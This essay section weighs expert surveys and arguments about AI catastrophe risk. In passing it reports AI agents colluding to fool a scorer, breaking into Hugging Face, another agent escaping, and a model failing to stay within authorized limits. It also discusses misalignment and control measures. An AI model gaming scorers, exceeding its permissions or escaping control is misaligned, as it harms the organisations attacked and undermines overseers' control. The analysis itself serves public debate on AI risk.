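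A perfect score in a set of games is not enough to show that AGI has arrived, and a claim of superintelligence needs far more evidence, because superintelligence has to extend to virtually every field. METR found that current models could not design even one useful test of AI. That limit may not be permanent, since models have overcome other limits quickly, but the test results contradict the claim that models already exceed people at everything.

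Test scores are also a poor measure of danger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard version of ARC-AGI-3, but it was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face.

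## Where researchers disagree about the fear

Test scores can't settle how dangerous AI is, so people often ask AI researchers, who disagree. When AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, asked more than a thousand of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

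| What would cause it | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity, so the second answer, about losing control, should be no higher than the first, about AI advances in general. It was 3.2 points higher on average, more than chance would easily produce. YouGov's respondents made the same kind of error about nuclear war, and experts also seem to judge a danger likelier when the question names it specifically.

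Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as all variations on "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance". The 5% was the median answer, which means only that at least half of the researchers surveyed answered 5% or less and at least half answered 5% or more.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the next round, which the project ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the average answer to the general question was 18.3% and that the median had doubled to 10%.

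That doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. In 2023, somewhat less than half of the researchers answered 10% or more to the general question, and in 2024, 51% did so across all three versions. Once more than half answer 10% or more, the median moves from 5% to 10%, even if few people changed their minds.

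The expected dates moved further. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do every job.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Since occupations consist of tasks, the forecasts in the two columns ought to be close, but they have stayed more than fifty years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They also found that researchers asked when machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task said 17 years, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Neither way of asking is obviously right, so a headline date such as 2047 is a compromise between two quite different answers.

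Estimates of extinction risk can be even more sensitive to how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of some rare events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such anchoring among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing and selection bias.

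#### Who replies

The researchers who replied may not be representative, because only about 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in the following round. Suppose 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 30% of the others would have. With a 10% response rate, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, project leader Katja Grace argues that a bias this large is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of the people who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. These checks are good evidence that a committed minority did not create the result, but they don't measure the views of people who never opened the email.

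Grace contrasts her survey with a larger one from University College London (UCL), which had a response rate of 4%. Portfolio reports that only 3% of researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because a researcher can think that extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still name misinformation as their main worry. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. British adults showed a similar gap between open questions and lists.

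Estimates of the risk also depend on which experts are asked. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment this century. They have studied the arguments longest, but people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to make a career of studying them.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same link between familiarity and concern among 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might worry them, or they may have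 looked at the subject briefly, judged it unpromising and stopped reading. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations. Still, 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes the spread of estimates as a sign that there is no consensus for outsiders to defer to. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He is right that there is no consensus, but the answers also refute the reassuring belief that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. Grace gives refuting that belief as a main reason to collect such guesses.

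*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Since models learn from what people write, their 10% probably reflects the human debate and is not an independent estimate.

#### Methods and dates

Researchers are more united in doubting that current methods are enough to reach AGI. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey predates the results of 2026, and most of its respondents were academics.

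A newer poll, by the technology news site Cybernews, has a much weaker sample. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the site questioned 103 people who had contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough and 19.4% said that they are enough. In response to another question, 22.3% said they believed AGI already exists. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by eight to ten percentage points from chance alone.

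The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly and later checks their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

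The institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the closest match to events. The institute corrected the report after critics noticed the error.

So far, experts seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median panellist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought a solution by AI was about 27 years away. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these problems, and if the proof that thezvi reported in November 2026 holds up, it came three years after that survey.

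Company leaders have erred in the other direction. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and 2026 is nearly over.

### Researchers and the public

Pew put the same questions to about 1,000 American AI experts and more than 5,000 other adults, and published the comparison in April 2025. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public was more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 15% of the experts were.

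In 71% of the forecasts from the institute's panel, the public expected less progress than the experts did. For instance, experts thought that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. This is evidence against the explanation that the public fears AI because it imagines machines far beyond what researchers expect. People can evidently dislike where AI is going without expecting rapid progress.

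Researchers tend to be optimistic overall but still fear the worst case. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought machines that outperform people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Public polls rarely include a way to express both views.

More than half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. The same survey produced the extinction estimates, so most of these researchers can't have meant that there is nothing to fear.

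Researchers also do not share the public's wish for a slower pace. In December 2024, 34% of those surveyed said faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% said slower progress and 29% said the current speed. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey, apparently the Cybernews poll, favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI. The two samples differ too much to measure any shift.

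### The view that the fear is warranted and late

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most extreme case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI by training it instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses the resulting goals or can read them. Those goals may match the trainers' wishes only while the system has few options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, but people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such goals would want resources that humans need to live, and would be able to take them. People would get no second attempt, so they want an international ban before anyone builds a superintelligence.

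Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, similarly worries that there are few examples of a more intelligent being staying under the control of a less intelligent one, but he draws a less certain conclusion. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence, along with Bengio and many people outside the field. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one made a demand, which was to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

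Estimates within this camp differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at almost 100% and Hinton and Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, at about 50%. Hinton has also given 10–20%, which allows for the opinions of colleagues who worry less. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Ranking these estimates together is misleading because they rest on different time limits and assumptions.

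Modest disagreements about individual steps can also lead to a large disagreement about the overall risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, if the earlier ones have happened, puts the chance of catastrophe at 66%. Someone who gives each a 50% chance puts it at 6%.

A good reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers can test a model, find a bad habit and retrain it, whereas evolution could not inspect or correct its products. Some mismatch between goals and training is likely, but it need not be lethal or stay hidden until it is too late. The attack on Hugging Face gives each side some support. A bad habit that the agents had learned in training carried over to a real company, but OpenAI traced the habit afterwards and reported that the protections in its products greatly weakened it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such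 correction only works on systems weak enough to catch.

### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Their examples of normal technology include electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products and adopting them, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to reorganize the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, with adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

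"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. It argues that people decide how much power to give a system and can use familiar controls such as monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shut-offs. It also argues that a policy of resilience would be useful whether or not the worst forecasts are right.

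OpenAI's figures on its own research fit this account well. Few companies have more reason to use agents or more skill in using them, yet OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the longer tasks they try alone.

The argument's weak point is that a dangerous system can do harm before ordinary businesses adopt it. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not a product. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected the leading companies to keep their most capable models for internal use. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers no protection inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly respond that OpenAI neglected the controls they recommend when it let testing continue after an alarm. That makes the incident look more preventable, but it also shows that a leading company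 may not use normal precautions when it needs them.

### Extinction talk as a distraction

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the whole argument about superintelligence starts from a mistake. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes language models as machines for producing plausible text, and "AI" as largely a marketing term. In their view, people who promise paradise and people who predict doom are alike because both tell the public that the machines are becoming all-powerful. Meanwhile, they argue, employers use the technology to cut wages, and governments use it to make unfair decisions.

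El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, adds that the fear helps large companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape rules on competition and privacy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, has traced the funding behind the warnings. By her count in 2023, donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had given about half a billion dollars to organizations concerned with existential risk from AI.

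That funding can explain why an idea has conferences, fellowships and a steady supply of spokespeople, which affects how worry spreads. It doesn't show that the idea is false, any more than public money for climate science shows that the planet isn't warming. Two prominent donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also early investors in Anthropic, so philanthropy and business are not fully separate. AI Impacts has had to answer a related suspicion about its survey. Grace says that funding for such work was easy to find, and that much of the money raised for the survey went to paying respondents so that more people, including those who weren't concerned, would reply.

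The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi count against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about present harms. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 raises a different problem for the claim, because loss of control became a present harm with a real victim, and the company at fault faced a lawsuit instead of gaining immunity. Bender and Hanna might even accept Bonta's argument in that suit, which blames the company's choices, since people who reject the science fiction can still object to running these agents carelessly.

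### Current methods as a dead end

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. They learn mostly from text, he argues, while a child learns how the world works by watching and acting in it. He has also made a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token and can't recover, then

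chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is entirely correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

Recent results contradict the assumption that models can't recover from mistakes. In METR's tests, Astra finished a week's worth of human work, which it could hardly have done if every mistake ruined the result. Today's models often detect an error in their working and go back. LeCun's point is strongest for tasks where no test or proof checker reveals the mistake, and METR found models weak on such tasks.

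Gary Marcus's main objection is that neural networks handle unfamiliar situations badly, so developers need to combine them with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3's new games is hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about unfamiliar situations. His claim that neural networks need symbolic programs has held up better. Modern agents write and run code, and mathematicians check the agents' proofs with Lean, so the agents' achievements don't show that a language model alone would be enough.

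Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, other kinds of AI could still be dangerous. Developers can change their methods, and LeCun has started a company to build an alternative. To justify his 0% estimate for the chance of a catastrophe, listed in *The Economics of p(doom)*, he therefore also has to show that the next kind of system will be controllable. He thinks engineers can build in firm limits on what it may do. Marcus, who signed the pause letter, doesn't rely on that claim.

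### A claim from late 2025, a year on

On 30 November 2025, El Louadi wrote that the case for catastrophe depended on three phenomena that had never appeared: sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and intractable lethal misalignment. Each of these was tested in 2026.

The first claim still holds in its strict form. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. It adds that such results alone don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

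Two of El Louadi's supporting arguments were weak from the start. He plotted an "observed" path of falling loss with no sudden acceleration, but he had calculated it from the growth in compute using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. That law is a smooth formula, so the path couldn't have revealed a break. He also noted that yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

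Whether models have shown strategic awareness depends on the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to fool a scorer without being instructed to. That is strategic behaviour by any ordinary standard, so the claim that strategic awareness has simply not been observed is untenable. Lethal misalignment has not occurred, and nobody knows yet whether the milder misalignment seen in 2026 can be fixed.

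El Louadi also argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. That absence is evidence only to the extent that an explosion should have been expected by now. For most of those years no program could do useful AI research, so even a firm believer in Good's argument would not have expected one. The absence of an explosion since 2025 is much stronger evidence.

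### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some critics accuse AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem powerful and to win regulations that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. If that were the main reason for the warnings, we would expect people with nothing to sell to worry much less, insiders to be calmer in private than in public, and the companies to avoid any precaution that costs them money.

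Survey results count against the first prediction. The researchers AI Impacts surveys publish at academic venues, and its latest sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading companies, but the median answer was still 10%. In 2023, academics and people in industry both had medians of at least 5%.

There is less evidence about what insiders say privately, and it comes from the insiders themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his statement that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that "This is not a marketing stunt". He said that many executives and senior researchers toned down their fears for the press, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear were marketing. His resignation and his accusation that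 Anthropic was reckless also make it seem less likely that he was promoting the company.

Others spoke up after him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano describing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave the period as "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten.

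Palisade Research, a non-profit, then released filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative, so the interviews show that some insiders are sincerely afraid but cannot show how common that fear is.

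The best test of whether a company believes its own warnings is whether it gives something up as a precaution, because warnings are easy to make. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. In late September it paused more work after another agent escaped, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. A company that only wanted its technology to seem dangerous would be unlikely to give up a product. But by then OpenAI also risked lawsuits and another embarrassing attack, so caution was partly in its own interest. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

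Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, is harder to interpret. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Accepting evaluators is a risk for a company because they could embarrass it, but an agreement on pace could also protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

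Critics can reasonably ask why leaders who put the risk at 10–25% keep building. Suppose a chief executive expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if every company races, and 19% if their own company drops out. The company would lose everything by dropping out, and the danger would fall by only one percentage point. A sincere executive might stay in the hope of making the race safer, and one who cared only about money would also stay, so staying is weak evidence of either motive. Irving thinks the companies make too much of this excuse. He thinks they exaggerate how far the problem is one of coordination, and that any of them could simply stop.
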